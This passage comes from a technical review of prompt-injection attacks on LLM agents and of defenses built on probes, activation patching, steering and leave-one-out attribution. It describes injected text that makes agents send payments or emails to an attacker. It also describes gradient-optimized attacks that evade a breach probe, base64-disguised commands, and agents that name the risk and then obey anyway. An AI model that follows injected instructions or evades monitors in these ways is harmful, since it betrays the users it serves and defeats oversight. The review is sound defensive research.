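The models also wrote only text and called no tools. All the inputs used one prompt format, so Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods to it. PIShield normally takes only the external text as input, but here they gave it the whole prompt. The exposure probe was trained on long AgentDojo runs, but here they used it to score single prompts. A low score is therefore weak evidence against the original method. Gupta and Tembey work at Operant AI, a security vendor, but none of the five methods is their own.

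### Separate probes for presence and breach

A more direct approach is to train a probe on the outcome. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, did this with attention, using a ratio for every head in the model:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

Qin and colleagues trained two logistic regressions on ratios computed from S_ins and S_data, the attention that the last input token gives to the developer's instruction and to the data, respectively. Attention Tracker's public code uses the same ratio, but only for a few selected heads. The existence probe was trained to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The breach probe was trained only on attacked inputs, to predict which injections the model would obey. Their defense, BASIS, rejects an input only if both probes flag it.

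The experiments covered six models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, translation, summarization and reading comprehension. Each attack included an instruction to output an exact phrase, such as "silver coins in a jar", so a simple text match showed whether it had worked.

The existence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. Among the attacked inputs, however, its score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which injections the model would obey. The breach probe averaged 0.953, ranging from 0.919 on translation to 0.982 on sentiment classification.

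The perfect score for presence reflects the similarity of the attacks more than the quality of the probe, because nearly all the attacks used some version of the same demand for an exact output. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 here, far above its 0.64 to 0.69 on the ignored attacks in Gupta and Tembey's more varied set. Its heads were chosen using commands to ignore the instruction and say a particular word, which closely resemble the attacks used here.

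Distinguishing obeyed injections from ignored ones reduces unnecessary refusals. With the simplest prompt template, Qwen3-8B obeyed 178 of 500 attacks on sentiment classification and ignored the other 322. A defense that rejects every detected injection would block those 322 inputs too. BASIS stopped 170 of the 178 obeyed attacks and blocked about 40 of the 322 ignored ones. It did worse on translation with Qwen3-32B, where, depending on the template, it blocked 22% to 38% of the ignored attacks and let through obeyed attacks amounting to 6% to 19% of all attempts.

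The breach probe's AUROC could also reflect which prompt template was in use. Qin and colleagues used six templates, and the two strongest repeat the task after the data. On sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B obeyed 265 of 500 attacks under the weakest template and none under the two strongest. If the attacks from all six templates are pooled, a score based only on the template would reach an AUROC of about 0.85. The result of 170 out of 178 comes from a single template, so differences between templates can't explain it, but the probe may still have learned which attack wordings tend to work.

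Attackers who can see the probe's scores can weaken it. Qin and colleagues used gradients to search for text that would hijack Qwen3-8B while keeping the breach score low. Of 50 such attacks, 45 worked on the undefended model and 12 still worked with BASIS in place.

Letting an ignored injection through is reasonable when the model gives a single answer. It is riskier for an agent, because the line about Mallory stays in the context and could take effect several steps later. Dong and colleagues have some evidence that agents' outcomes are harder to predict. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 across their held-out tests, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for probes trained to detect exposure. The outcome can depend on steps that happen after the probe reads the hidden state.

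Sampling also limits what a probe can predict. Two runs with identical input have essentially the same hidden states until the model samples its first output token. If an attack succeeds in half of such runs, a probe that reads the hidden states before that point can at most estimate the probability of success. It can't predict in which runs the attack will succeed.

### Stating the risk and acting anyway

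The gap between noticing an injection and resisting it also appears in what agents write. Qwen3-8B recognized the risk but took a non-defensive action in 47.0% of the 634 flagged turns that Dong and colleagues examined. It made an explicit defensive judgment and acted safely in only 22.1%. GPT-5.4 labeled each turn from its reasoning and action alone.

The 47.0% counts turns where the agent failed to mount a successful defense. Some of these are turns where it carried out or prepared the injected task, but not all need be, so the figure is not a compromise rate. When the agent explicitly defended itself, the attack later failed 92.9% of the time. Turns with an explicit defense made up only 47.8% of the turns from runs where the attack failed, so attacks often fail without an explicit defense in a given turn.

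Dong and colleagues also had another model rewrite injections until they worked, and kept 500 successful runs for each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The exposure probes still separated exposed turns from the others, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. So probes can detect exposure almost perfectly even in runs where the agent obeys the attacker.

They trace this signal to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before it learns to act as an assistant. Probes on the pretrained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.964 and 0.945. They hypothesize that later training fails to connect this latent knowledge to the model's actions. "Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects, since the position and length cues that Kale and Vishwanath identified would also be present in a pretrained model. The written reasoning is better evidence of knowledge because it contains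 an explicit statement of the risk.

To find out what the probes detected, Dong and colleagues inserted a multiple-choice question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured how strongly the model endorsed each of 128 statements. In the three models that resisted attacks best, the statement that best matched the probe was about injected instructions influencing the model's own planned response. In most of the others, it was about features of the text, such as a tool output containing a directive. This is consistent with the idea that recognizing an injection helps a model resist it when that recognition is tied to the next action, but it doesn't establish it, because there were only eight models and they also differed in size and training.

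### A reasoning prompt triggered by the probe

Dong and colleagues tried to close the gap with a defense called Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention. When the exposure probe's score passes 0.5, the software writes the first few sentences of the model's reasoning. These sentences state that the model has just seen untrusted tool content, must not carry out any task from it, and should use only the facts in it that the user's task requires. The intervention stays active for the next three turns.

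The researchers tested it on eight of the hardest AgentDojo settings and compared it with a version that adds the same sentences at every turn without consulting the probe. Utility is the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, every turn | ASR, probe-triggered | Utility, no defense | Utility, every turn | Utility, probe-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
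| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The added sentences provide nearly all of the security, since attacks fail about as often when the sentences are added without the probe. The probe leaves most ordinary work undisturbed, which raises utility by 15 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by less than one on Gemma. Some models need neither the sentences nor the probe. A safety reminder appended to every tool result cut the attack success rate to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma, with similar utility, but left it at 18.2% on Qwen3-8B.

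Dong and colleagues take these results as support for the knowledge–action gap, because the exposure signal becomes useful once it is linked to reasoning. That conclusion is stronger than the results justify, because the added sentences tell the model that it may have just read an injection, so they could work even in a model with no internal signal of its own.

The remaining failures are better evidence of a gap. Across 4,260 defended runs at several probe thresholds, 108 attacks succeeded despite the added sentences. In one of these runs, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. After the warning, the model restated the task, picked a suitable restaurant and wrote that it would give the details. Its next action was an email to the attacker's address.

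None of the attacks was optimized against the probe or the added sentences, so the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defense.

### Does predicting compromise reveal its cause?

A probe can predict compromise without detecting its cause. As with the role scores, wording could shift the model's attention and separately make it obey. The heads could also reflect a decision already reached in earlier layers. This is a real possibility for the breach probe, which relies mainly on middle and deep layers in the model for which Qin and colleagues describe the weights in most detail.

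The researchers argue that detecting an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct internal phenomena, because the two probes rely on largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically uses about 10 heads and the breach probe 100 to 300. But the researchers trained the probes on different labels and penalized the existence probe much more heavily for using many heads, so some of the difference comes from the method. The breach probe also gives many heads a positive weight, which means that more attention from those heads to the developer's instruction predicts that the model will disobey it. This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which injections succeed by drawing attention away from that instruction.

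Qin and colleagues did not disable or edit any of these heads, so BASIS, like Attention Tracker, lacks a causal test that changes the attention while leaving the text alone.

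## Which internal states change the agent's action when they are edited?

Activation patching can test whether a hidden state causes an agent's action, because it changes the state while leaving the text and the model's weights unchanged. In the small open models that researchers have mapped most closely, edits change the action when they are made in the later layers, either at the last token before the action or on the injected text. It is much less clear what the edited states represent. For example, one direction almost completely controls a simple choice between two tools but has no measurable effect on simulated attacks.

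### How activation patching works

Patching combines two runs of the same model. In the payment example, the recipient run could be the one in which the agent has read the line about Mallory and is about to send the money there. The donor run could be the same conversation with a harmless line of equal length in the file. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the donor input and save the hidden state hᴰ at one layer and one token position.
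2. Run the model on the recipient input and, at the same layer and position, replace its hidden state h with hᴰ.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of the unpatched recipient run.

Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score called a logit. The usual measure of a patch is how much it changes the difference between two logits, here for the first tokens of the two names:

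m = z(Alice) − z(Mallory)

This difference, m, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Alice's probability to Mallory's. If m is −2 before the patch, Mallory is about 7.4 times as likely as Alice. If m is +3 afterwards, Alice is about 20 times as likely as Mallory, so the patch has shifted m by 5 and flipped the choice. The shift is also positive when a patch moves the model toward Alice without flipping the choice.

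The meaning of a successful patch depends on the layer. Early in the model, the last token has received little information from the rest of the prompt, so patching it has little effect. At the final layer, the last token's state determines the next token, so patching it copies the donor's output whatever the task. A successful patch is most informative in the layers between, or when it replaces only part of the state.

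A patch can also change an action just by damaging the model's internal state. Experimenters therefore repeat the patch with a random change of the same size, with a state from an unrelated run, or at another position. If the random change has the same effect, as it did in Mogford's test of forged reasoning, the patch provides no evidence specific to the donor's state.

Patching in both directions gives stronger evidence. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) did this with attacks in tool descriptions. They copied the state from an attacked prompt into a harmless one to test whether it was sufficient to produce the attacked output, and copied the harmless state into the attacked prompt to test whether the attacked state was necessary. In Llama 3.3 70B, patches at layers 48 and 64 of 80 shifted the output as expected in both directions. But in 44 of the 50 cases, the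 two prompts led to the same first token without patching. In the other six, patching the harmless prompt changed the token in five cases, and patching the attacked prompt changed it in all six. These layers may also be late enough that the state already contains the choice.

The result may not carry over to web pages and emails, which reach the agent as tool outputs. In Syed and Yasaei's behavioral tests, models built for agent work followed 53.3% of the malicious instructions in tool descriptions but only 6.7% of those in tool outputs.

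### Request-patching

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) was an early use of patching against injected text. It studied retrieval tasks, in which a prompt contains a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place. Variengien and Winsor patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time.

Suppose the donor prompt asks for the city in one story, and the recipient prompt asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8b, a small model without chat training, patching before layer 13 left the model's answer, "Bob", unchanged. Patching after layer 27 made it answer with the city in the donor's story. Patching at layers 15 and 16 made it answer "Paris", which answers the donor's question about the recipient's story. The state at those layers therefore carried the question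 without the answer. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching, and found it in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers then added distractors to the stories, which made the model name the wrong city. They took the mid-layer state from one trusted prompt, which had no distractor and whose answer a person had checked, and patched it into the runs with distractors. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% on Pythia-12b and from 0% to 70.5% on Pythia-410m. On stories without distractors, accuracy was 98% or higher after patching.

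Variengien and Winsor checked whether the patched model was still working normally by comparing it with a run on an ordinary prompt that joined the donor's question to the recipient's story. The attention patterns and the contributions of the late-layer components differed by less than 12%. Few patching experiments on injections include this kind of check.

The distractors were much simpler than an attack on an agent. The one that made Pythia-12b answer incorrectly was a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that gave a false location for the story. All the questions asked for the city, and the answers were single tokens. The method also needs a trusted run with the same request, and it restores only the request. If the request was to pay Alice and a file listed Mallory's account number as hers, the patched agent would still pay Mallory.

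### The role direction and the choice of tool

Yu and colleagues used patching to study how a model chooses a tool. They began with source role, meaning whether a command is an instruction to follow or data to process. For example, "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes the command an instruction, while "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes it data. They wrote 1,440 prompts by combining 60 commands with six sets of paraphrases, the two roles and two formats, one with the command in quotation marks and one without.

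In the strictest test, quotation marks appeared with one role in the training data and with the other in the test data, so a probe that relied on them would fail. The probe's AUROC on this test was 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B, the figure given earlier, and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that saw only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

The role direction is the difference between the average hidden states for the two roles, scaled to length 1:

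d = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖

Yu and colleagues used it to split a patch in two. With P = ddᵀ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d, the parallel and perpendicular patches are:

h∥ = h + P(hᴰ − h)

h⊥ = h + (I − P)(hᴰ − h)

Here I is the identity matrix. For example, in two dimensions with d = (1, 0), h = (1, 4) and hᴰ = (5, 2), the parallel patch replaces only the value along the role direction with the donor's, giving (5, 4). The perpendicular patch replaces everything else, giving (1, 2).

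They applied these patches to 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, the user wanted either the weather or a calculation, and the model had to reply with the name of the right tool. Each patch replaced the state at the pre-action token, the last input token before the model acts. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Layer | Logit shift, full patch | Logit shift, parallel | Logit shift, perpendicular | Choices flipped, parallel | Choices flipped, perpendicular |
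|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 28.51 | 5.23 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 33.26 | 6.81 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 38.64 | 7.52 | 98% | 7% |

From layer 18 on, the parallel patch produces about 80% of the full patch's effect, although it changes only one coordinate out of several thousand. The full patch's effect also rises suddenly in Llama-3.1-8B, from less than 0.5 at layer 12 to 14.3 at layer 16. With six tools instead of two, a full patch at layer 20 made Qwen choose the donor's tool in 96.8% of cases.

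Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states reveal a command's role several layers before edits along the role direction have much effect on the model's choice of tool. They call this a readability–actionability gap. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because the donor and the recipient need different tools but have the same role, as both are instructions from the user.

The formula for the parallel patch shows why this is a problem. If d measured only role, two instructions would have nearly the same value along it, and P(hᴰ − h) would be close to zero. Shifts of 28 to 39 logits suggest that d also reflects the difference between asking for the weather and asking for a calculation. This could easily happen, since the example prompts for the two roles also differ in the next step they call for, which is executing a request or summarizing a note. The lack of effect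 at layers 8 to 16 is equally hard to interpret, because with no difference in role to transfer, the patch couldn't show whether role matters there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a change of role.

### Swapping states between hijacked and resisted runs

Yu and colleagues studied attacks by pairing runs from AgentDojo's Slack environment. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and the same framing of the tool output, but the agent obeyed the injection in one and resisted it in the other. The researchers then swapped the full states at the pre-action token between the two runs.

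Edits at layers 18 to 22 had the largest effects. At layer 20, putting the state from hijacked runs into runs that had resisted the attack raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 65.4%. A random direction, a random state from the same layer and a patch at another position gave an ASR of only 5.6% to 7.5%. The reverse swap lowered the ASR of hijacked runs to 15.2%. The increase is more convincing than the decrease because random damage rarely helps an attack.

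By layer 20, the state just before the action is enough to determine the outcome in most runs. But the swap transfers everything that differs between the two runs, possibly including a finished decision to call the attacker's tool. It therefore identifies a state that controls the action but doesn't show how the injected text produced it.

With the patch at layer 24, outcomes moved back toward those of the unpatched runs. One possible reason is that a tool call takes many tokens. Later tokens attend to the patched position at every layer, but the state there is altered only in the layers above the edit, so patching at a higher layer leaves more of the original computation available to them.

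### Edits without a donor run

A deployed defense has no donor run to copy from, so Yu and colleagues also tested an edit that needs only a direction. For attacks on AgentDojo they used a different direction from the one for source role, the average state of hijacked training runs minus that of resisted ones. The edit is:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d

Here μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit only changes states whose h·d is above μ. If μ is 10 and a state's h·d is 12, setting λ to 1 lowers h·d to 10.

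They applied the edit at different positions in the same 96 runs for each model. The table gives the ASR.

| Position of the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Pre-action token | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

On Qwen, the edit at the pre-action token prevented 51 of the 81 successful attacks and caused no new ones. The agents still completed about 95% of tasks when nobody attacked them.

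Of these experiments, editing the internal states of the injected text comes closest to linking untrusted content to an action. The edit changes only those states, so any effect on the action must pass through them. However, the control is weaker here than for the pre-action token, because the control edits only one random token and an injection usually has many. Editing a harmless passage of the same length would be a fairer comparison.

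In a larger test on 240 Slack attacks, this direction lowered ASR more than the one for source role did. On Qwen, the Slack direction lowered ASR from 34.6% to 21.2%, while the role direction left it at 33.8%, about the same as a random direction (34.2%). The pattern was the same on Llama, where a Slack direction lowered ASR from 32.5% to 19.5% and the role direction left it at 31.6%.

The role direction carries some information about attacks, since it separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727 at layer 20 of Qwen, the layer used for the Slack edits. But editing along it had almost no effect. These results therefore give little support to the idea that a model obeys an injection because of where the injected command falls on this particular role direction. They do not settle the separate claim by Ye and colleagues about conversational roles such as user and tool, which was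 measured with different probes.

Edits can also affect the arguments of a tool call. In a separate test with six tools, tool outputs contained a malicious argument, such as the attacker's email address. An edit at layer 24 of Qwen cut the share of calls that used the malicious argument from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on clean outputs fell by 1.3 percentage points.

### Longer runs and other channels

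The effect of an edit at a single token can fade over several steps. On the 96 Qwen runs, moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 31.3% to 54.2%. Nearly all of the increase came from runs of three or more steps, where the ASR rose from 38.6% to 84.1%. In one-step runs, it rose only from 22.5% to 25.0%.

Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 kept the attack success rate at 32.3%, and editing at both layer 20 and layer 22 brought it to 27.1%. Yu and colleagues found that attention to the tags around the tool output rose between layers 20 and 24. This is consistent with the model attending to the injected text again after the edit, though they did not identify the components responsible. A defense should edit the untrusted text itself, since that text remains in the context after the agent's next action.

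Directions also transfer poorly between sources of text, which Yu and colleagues call channels. A direction built from synthetic tool outputs cut the ASR on similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4% but had little effect on Slack attacks or on attacks through the agent's stored memory. A direction built from memory examples cut the ASR of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. Even Slack and Workspace, two environments in the same benchmark, needed separate directions, since a Slack direction lowered the ASR of Workspace attacks only from a baseline of 31.2% to 30.5%.

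Directions generalize better within one environment. When Yu and colleagues left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested on that family, the edit kept 70% to 75% of its effect. The direction from synthetic tool outputs lowered the ASR of plain commands from 85.1% to 8.5%, but only from 45.2% to 39.1% for commands disguised in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits.

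By contrast, a probe can still read a command's role across channels. Removing the part of the hidden state that identifies the channel lowered the role probe's AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.958. If a single internal variable made models obey injected text, a direction that captured it should have worked in both Slack and Workspace. Either these models have no such variable, or the directions mostly capture features specific to each environment, such as the tools attackers try to use there.

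### How a patched direction can mislead

Even a patch that changes the output exactly as predicted can give the wrong explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, it computes:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

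Patching from a donor with x = 5 into a recipient with x = 3, along a direction made of equal parts of the first two units, changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2·1 + 3 = 5. Neither unit carries x to the output in a normal run, although the patch appears to show where the network stores x. The patch changes the output by taking the difference between donor and recipient in the disconnected unit and adding half of it to the dormant unit.

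The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences where it must work out which of two people receives something. Patching along a direction inside one of its MLP layers reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the right name. If the direction had been part of the model's normal computation, neither check should have removed so much of the effect.

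Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely because all of a token's information has to pass through it. Yu and colleagues patched the residual stream in their tool-choice experiment, and the full patch had a larger effect than the parallel patch. GPT-2's MLP layer showed the reverse pattern, so their result is probably not an instance of this illusion. The weaker part of their result is the claim about what the direction represents.

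Edits can also push a state outside the range it has in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which adding the difference between two class averages flips the decision. For one kind of input, the flip happens only because the edit activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the edited state back into the natural range removed the flip. An edit can also look harmless in one context and change behavior in another, so the researchers advise reporting how far edited states fall from the natural range and testing them in several contexts.

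This concern applies to the edits without a donor. In the larger AgentDojo tests, Yu and colleagues set λ to 32. In the earlier example, that would move a state from 2 above the harmless average to 62 below it. An edit this strong can still be a useful defense, and it reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. But its success is weak evidence that the model uses the direction in the same way without the edit.

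### Defenses that edit hidden states

Several groups have built defenses on such edits. *ARGUS (2025)*, a defense for models that also process images or other media, appends two answers to the same injected input, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker. It trains a probe to tell the resulting states apart and uses the probe's weights as the steering direction, though the model itself may not use that direction.

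Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, edit attention instead. They observed that successful injections concentrate the model's attention on a few tokens. For each head they calculate a focus score from the attention weights a on the N tokens of the context, averaged over the tokens the model generates:

focus = 1 − average of [ −(1/log N) Σ a·log a ]

The score is 0 if attention is spread evenly over the context and 1 if it all falls on one token. When a detector based on these patterns raises an alarm, the system weakens attention to the suspicious tokens and strengthens attention to the user's task, so the agent can continue instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.4% and a gain of more than 50% in task utility.

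Unlike Attention Tracker and BASIS, ICON changes attention without changing the text. This is still an imperfect causal test, because strengthening attention to the user's task might restore the right action whatever happens to the injected tokens.

The most careful causal screening is by Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*. This defense has no detector. It subtracts a fixed direction from every token of every tool result while the model reads its input, then restores the state's original length:

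h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the usual spread of states along d, and α is the strength of the edit. The direction d comes from pairs of runs in which the model follows or resists an embedded instruction. Russinovich uses a direction only if subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and adding it makes the model follow more, without stopping the model from acting.

Four of the five models passed both tests. The second test was impossible on the fifth, Gemma-4-31B, because it already followed every injection in the test set. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the share of injections the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. Random directions never raised attack success. Two other directions separated attacks cleanly but did not steer the model. A direction for conversational role affected obedience in one model but not in another.

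The edit reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that compromised the agent from 10–49%, depending on the model, to 0.6–7.9%. Utility on ordinary tasks stayed at 93–100% of its original level. In four of the models, the edit moved states by 5 to 12 times their usual spread, so the warning about unnatural states applies here too. However, the two-way test makes it unlikely that the edit works simply by damaging the model.

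CounterSteer works much better against attacks that call an extra tool than against those that change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. For changed arguments, Russinovich's probes detected the model's decision while it was writing the argument, but not at the earlier positions tested. Steering the tool results or the model's output did not remove the problem. These results seem to conflict with the large reduction in malicious arguments that Yu and colleagues measured. This may be because most of Russinovich's models reason at length before they act, and so settle on an argument later than Qwen-2.5-7B, which writes the call almost immediately.

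### Tracing one payment to the hidden line

The experiments so far show that certain edits change what agents do on average. To show that the hidden line caused one particular payment to Mallory, an experimenter would need a donor run that differs from the recipient run only in that line, as in the example at the start of this section. The experimenter would patch the states at the line's own tokens, because a patch at the pre-action token mixes the line's effect with the effects of everything else in the context.

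Putting the harmless states into the hijacked run should make the agent pay Alice again, which is a stricter requirement than making it stop. Putting the hidden line's states into the clean run should make it pay Mallory. As with gradients, the measurement should be taken at the recipient's name. An equally large edit to another passage in the file should leave the payment unchanged.

A patch that has no effect doesn't rule out the hidden line as a cause, since a second copy in another file could still cause the payment. Makelov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that normally inactive backup components can take over when an edit disables the usual ones.

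Patching the line's tokens at every layer, while keeping the rest of the conversation the same, gives exactly the output the model would have produced from the harmless text, because the line affects later tokens only through those states. The experimenter could change the text instead. Patching only some layers or attention heads adds information, because it can show the route by which the line affected the payment.

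## What does rerunning the agent without the untrusted text show?

Rerunning an agent on changed input measures influence directly, without access to the model's internals. Researchers can also check internal signals against reruns. For example, if an attention score links an action to a particular file, deleting that file should change the action. Several defenses now run such tests before an agent acts, and in their developers' evaluations they stop nearly all attacks in standard benchmarks. They can still miss an injection if a second copy appears elsewhere or if the injection has already shaped the agent's reasoning.

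A single rerun can mislead, because models sample their outputs. If the agent pays Mallory in 60% of runs, a rerun with the line still in place has a 40% chance of ending differently. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) instead samples several new answers after withholding one piece of information and holding everything else fixed. It counts how often the answer that the piece supported still appears, and uses two thresholds to label the piece influential, non-influential or unscored. It then uses these labels to check the model's statements about which information it relied on.

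### Leave-one-out scores in CausalArmor

Resampling is unnecessary if the model reports probabilities, because an experimenter can score the same action under each version of the context. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a defense on this idea. It runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or executing a program. It then deletes the user's request and each tool result in turn, and computes a leave-one-out score for each deleted part X, much as Qian and colleagues did for single sentences:

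Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Here Y is the proposed action and C is the full context. CausalArmor divides the score by the number of tokens in Y, because differences in log-probability tend to add up over a long call.

The table works through the payment example with invented log-probabilities, assuming that each call is 20 tokens long.

| Proposed call | Full context | Without the request | Without the file | Request's score per token | File's score per token |
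|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Mallory | −2 | −4 | −42 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Pay Alice | −1 | −41 | −21 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The payment to Mallory barely depends on the user's request and depends heavily on the file. For the payment to Alice, the request matters more. CausalArmor flags a tool result S if its score per token exceeds that of the user's request U, less a margin τ:

score(S) > score(U) − τ

At the default τ of 0, the defense flags the file when the agent tries to pay Mallory (2.0 > 0.1) but not when it tries to pay Alice (1.0 < 2.0). Raising τ to 1.5 would flag the file in both cases. Dividing by length doesn't change the result when τ is 0, because both scores have the same divisor. For any other τ, it keeps the margin comparable between short and long calls.

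The payment to Alice passes this test only because of the numbers I chose. A long account number is almost impossible to guess without the file, so it could raise the file's score above the request's. An audit by Ahad and colleagues found that causal guardrail scores can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

When CausalArmor flags a tool result, a second language model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. The defense also replaces everything the agent has written since the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent then chooses its action again. In one banking run where the agent's earlier text was not replaced, a notice from a landlord contained an injection claiming that the full text would appear only after a payment. The sanitizer removed the injection, but the agent's earlier text still treated the payment as required, and the agent sent the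 money. Replacing the agent's earlier text lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

Many commercial models don't report the probabilities needed to compute the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore use a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a proxy. It can process all the versions of the context in one batch. Proxies with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks on a Gemini 3 Pro agent. Because the scores measure how the text affects the proxy, they show only indirectly how it affects the agent. That may be good enough for an alarm, but someone checking an agent's internal signals should rerun the agent's own model.

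On AgentDojo, attacks on a Gemini 3 Pro agent succeeded 5.1% to 8.9% of the time, depending on their wording. CausalArmor lowered the attack success rate to 0.11% or less, but the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed fell from 92.8% to 86.6%. A defense that has a language model sanitize tool results without first testing their influence was nearly as secure, with an attack success rate of 0.1% to 0.3%, but task completion fell to 77.3%. The sanitizer therefore provides most of the security, and the leave-one-out test mainly keeps harmless text from being sanitized.

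Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor against a stronger attacker, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product database as the conversation proceeds. CausalArmor cut the attacker's success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%.

### A bound that assumes the sanitizer works

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds. Let Y* be the action the user wants, Y a malicious action, C′ the context after sanitization and S′ the sanitized text in it. Rearranging the leave-one-out formula gives, for any action Y:

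log P(Y | C′) = log P(Y | C′ without S′) + Δ(Y)

Here Δ(Y) is the support that the sanitized text still gives to Y. Subtracting this equation from the same one for Y* gives:

log P(Y* | C′) − log P(Y | C′) = [log P(Y* | C′ without S′) − log P(Y | C′ without S′)] + [Δ(Y*) − Δ(Y)]

The proof assumes that the first bracket is at least β, a positive number, which means that the model prefers the user's action when the suspicious text is absent. It also assumes that the second bracket is at least γ, another positive number, which means that the sanitized text supports the user's action more than the malicious one. The gap in log-probability is then at least β + γ. Since P(Y* | C′) can't exceed 1:

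P(Y | C′) ≤ exp(−(β + γ))

Adding up this limit over M malicious actions and T steps gives the bound:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions, and β and γ both equal to 5, the limit is 200 × exp(−10), or about 0.9%. If the sanitizer left enough of the injection to make γ equal to −5, the limit would be 200, which rules nothing out.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption about γ is essentially that the sanitizer works. Kim and colleagues support it by showing that sanitization sharply lowers the injected text's leave-one-out score, though they don't measure γ. The bound is also of little use for judging the detector. If the detector misses an injection, S′ is empty, and the assumption about β is then that the model resists the injection on its own.

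Another problem is that the proof takes M to be the number of malicious tools, which is small. But an attacker who changes the recipient of a payment uses a permitted tool, and the number of possible wrong account numbers is enormous.

### Replaying the same history in AttriGuard

AttriGuard, the defense by He and colleagues, weakens the untrusted text instead of deleting it. This is their practical approximation of the imagined context in which tool results supply facts but have no other influence. At each step where the agent proposes a tool call, the defense does the following:

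1. It has a language model rewrite the tool results so that they keep their facts but sound less like commands.
2. It builds a second context with the same user request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten tool results.
3. It asks the agent's model for its next action in that context.
4. It runs the original call only if the call survives, meaning that an equivalent call appears in the second run.

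Rewriting has three levels. The lightest turns structured data, such as tool-call format, into ordinary sentences. The middle level also turns direct address into third-person description, so an order to pay Mallory becomes a report that the text contains a request to pay Mallory. The strongest also weakens stated reasons, for instance by changing a claim that a payment is "required" to say it is "relevant". The main experiments use the middle level.

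Keeping the past actions identical prevents false alarms. If the second run started from the beginning, the agent might open files in a different order or group its calls differently, and these harmless differences would accumulate until the calls no longer matched.

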